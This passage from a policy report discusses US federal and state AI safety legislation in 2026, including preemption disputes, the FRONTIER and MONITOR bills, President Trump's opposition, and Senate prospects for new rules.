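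Safety groups would also give up much more by accepting preemption now than they would have in 2025, when the states had hardly begun to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration had recently recommended emergency shutdown powers, continuous independent oversight of large developers, and limits on the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI systems. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to continue the work.

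Some Republicans want to preserve state powers too. The White House helped stop a frontier safety bill in Utah in February, telling the state senate's Republican leader that it was "unfixable". Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Celeste Maloy, another Utah Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that SAFE "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

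The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, still wants one national rulebook. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few concern frontier safety, so even the July FRONTIER Act would have left most state AI laws in place.

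A federal minimum would still help companies somewhat, since it would displace weaker state rules on the same subjects and might persuade some legislatures that they do not need to act. But a developer would have to obey both the federal law and any stricter law in California, where most of the leading laboratories are based. Companies that accepted audits in June in exchange for a single standard have much less reason to accept them in exchange for a minimum.

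### Prospects under President Trump

The bills before Congress in December expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and perhaps a vote in December on a larger package. Eleven other bills based on the June draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor when Saxena wrote.

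President Trump is the main obstacle to these bills. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A statute might also reduce his power. His administration can already delay a model by asking, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make it give written reasons, meet deadlines and answer to a court. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current approach, but a president who prefers informal control may see little benefit in that.

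Democrats will need Republican votes to pass a bill in the Senate and far more to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that 60 Senate votes are probably achievable, because Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn want action. He is less hopeful that Congress could override a veto without weakening the rules so much that they do little good.

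He sees a better chance for measures that both parties already like, such as rules requiring companies to protect model weights from Chinese theft, stricter export controls, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill it has to pass, so that Trump would have to accept them or veto the whole bill. Republicans tried this with preemption in the 2025 defence bill and failed, but Democratic leaders will have more say over what goes into such bills in the new Congress.

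Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a broader framework in October. It combines federal safety standards and testing before release with protections for children and workers, and human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This combination would give unions and consumer groups a reason to campaign for a safety bill, and would bring employers, hospitals and banks into a fight that has so far mostly concerned a few AI developers.
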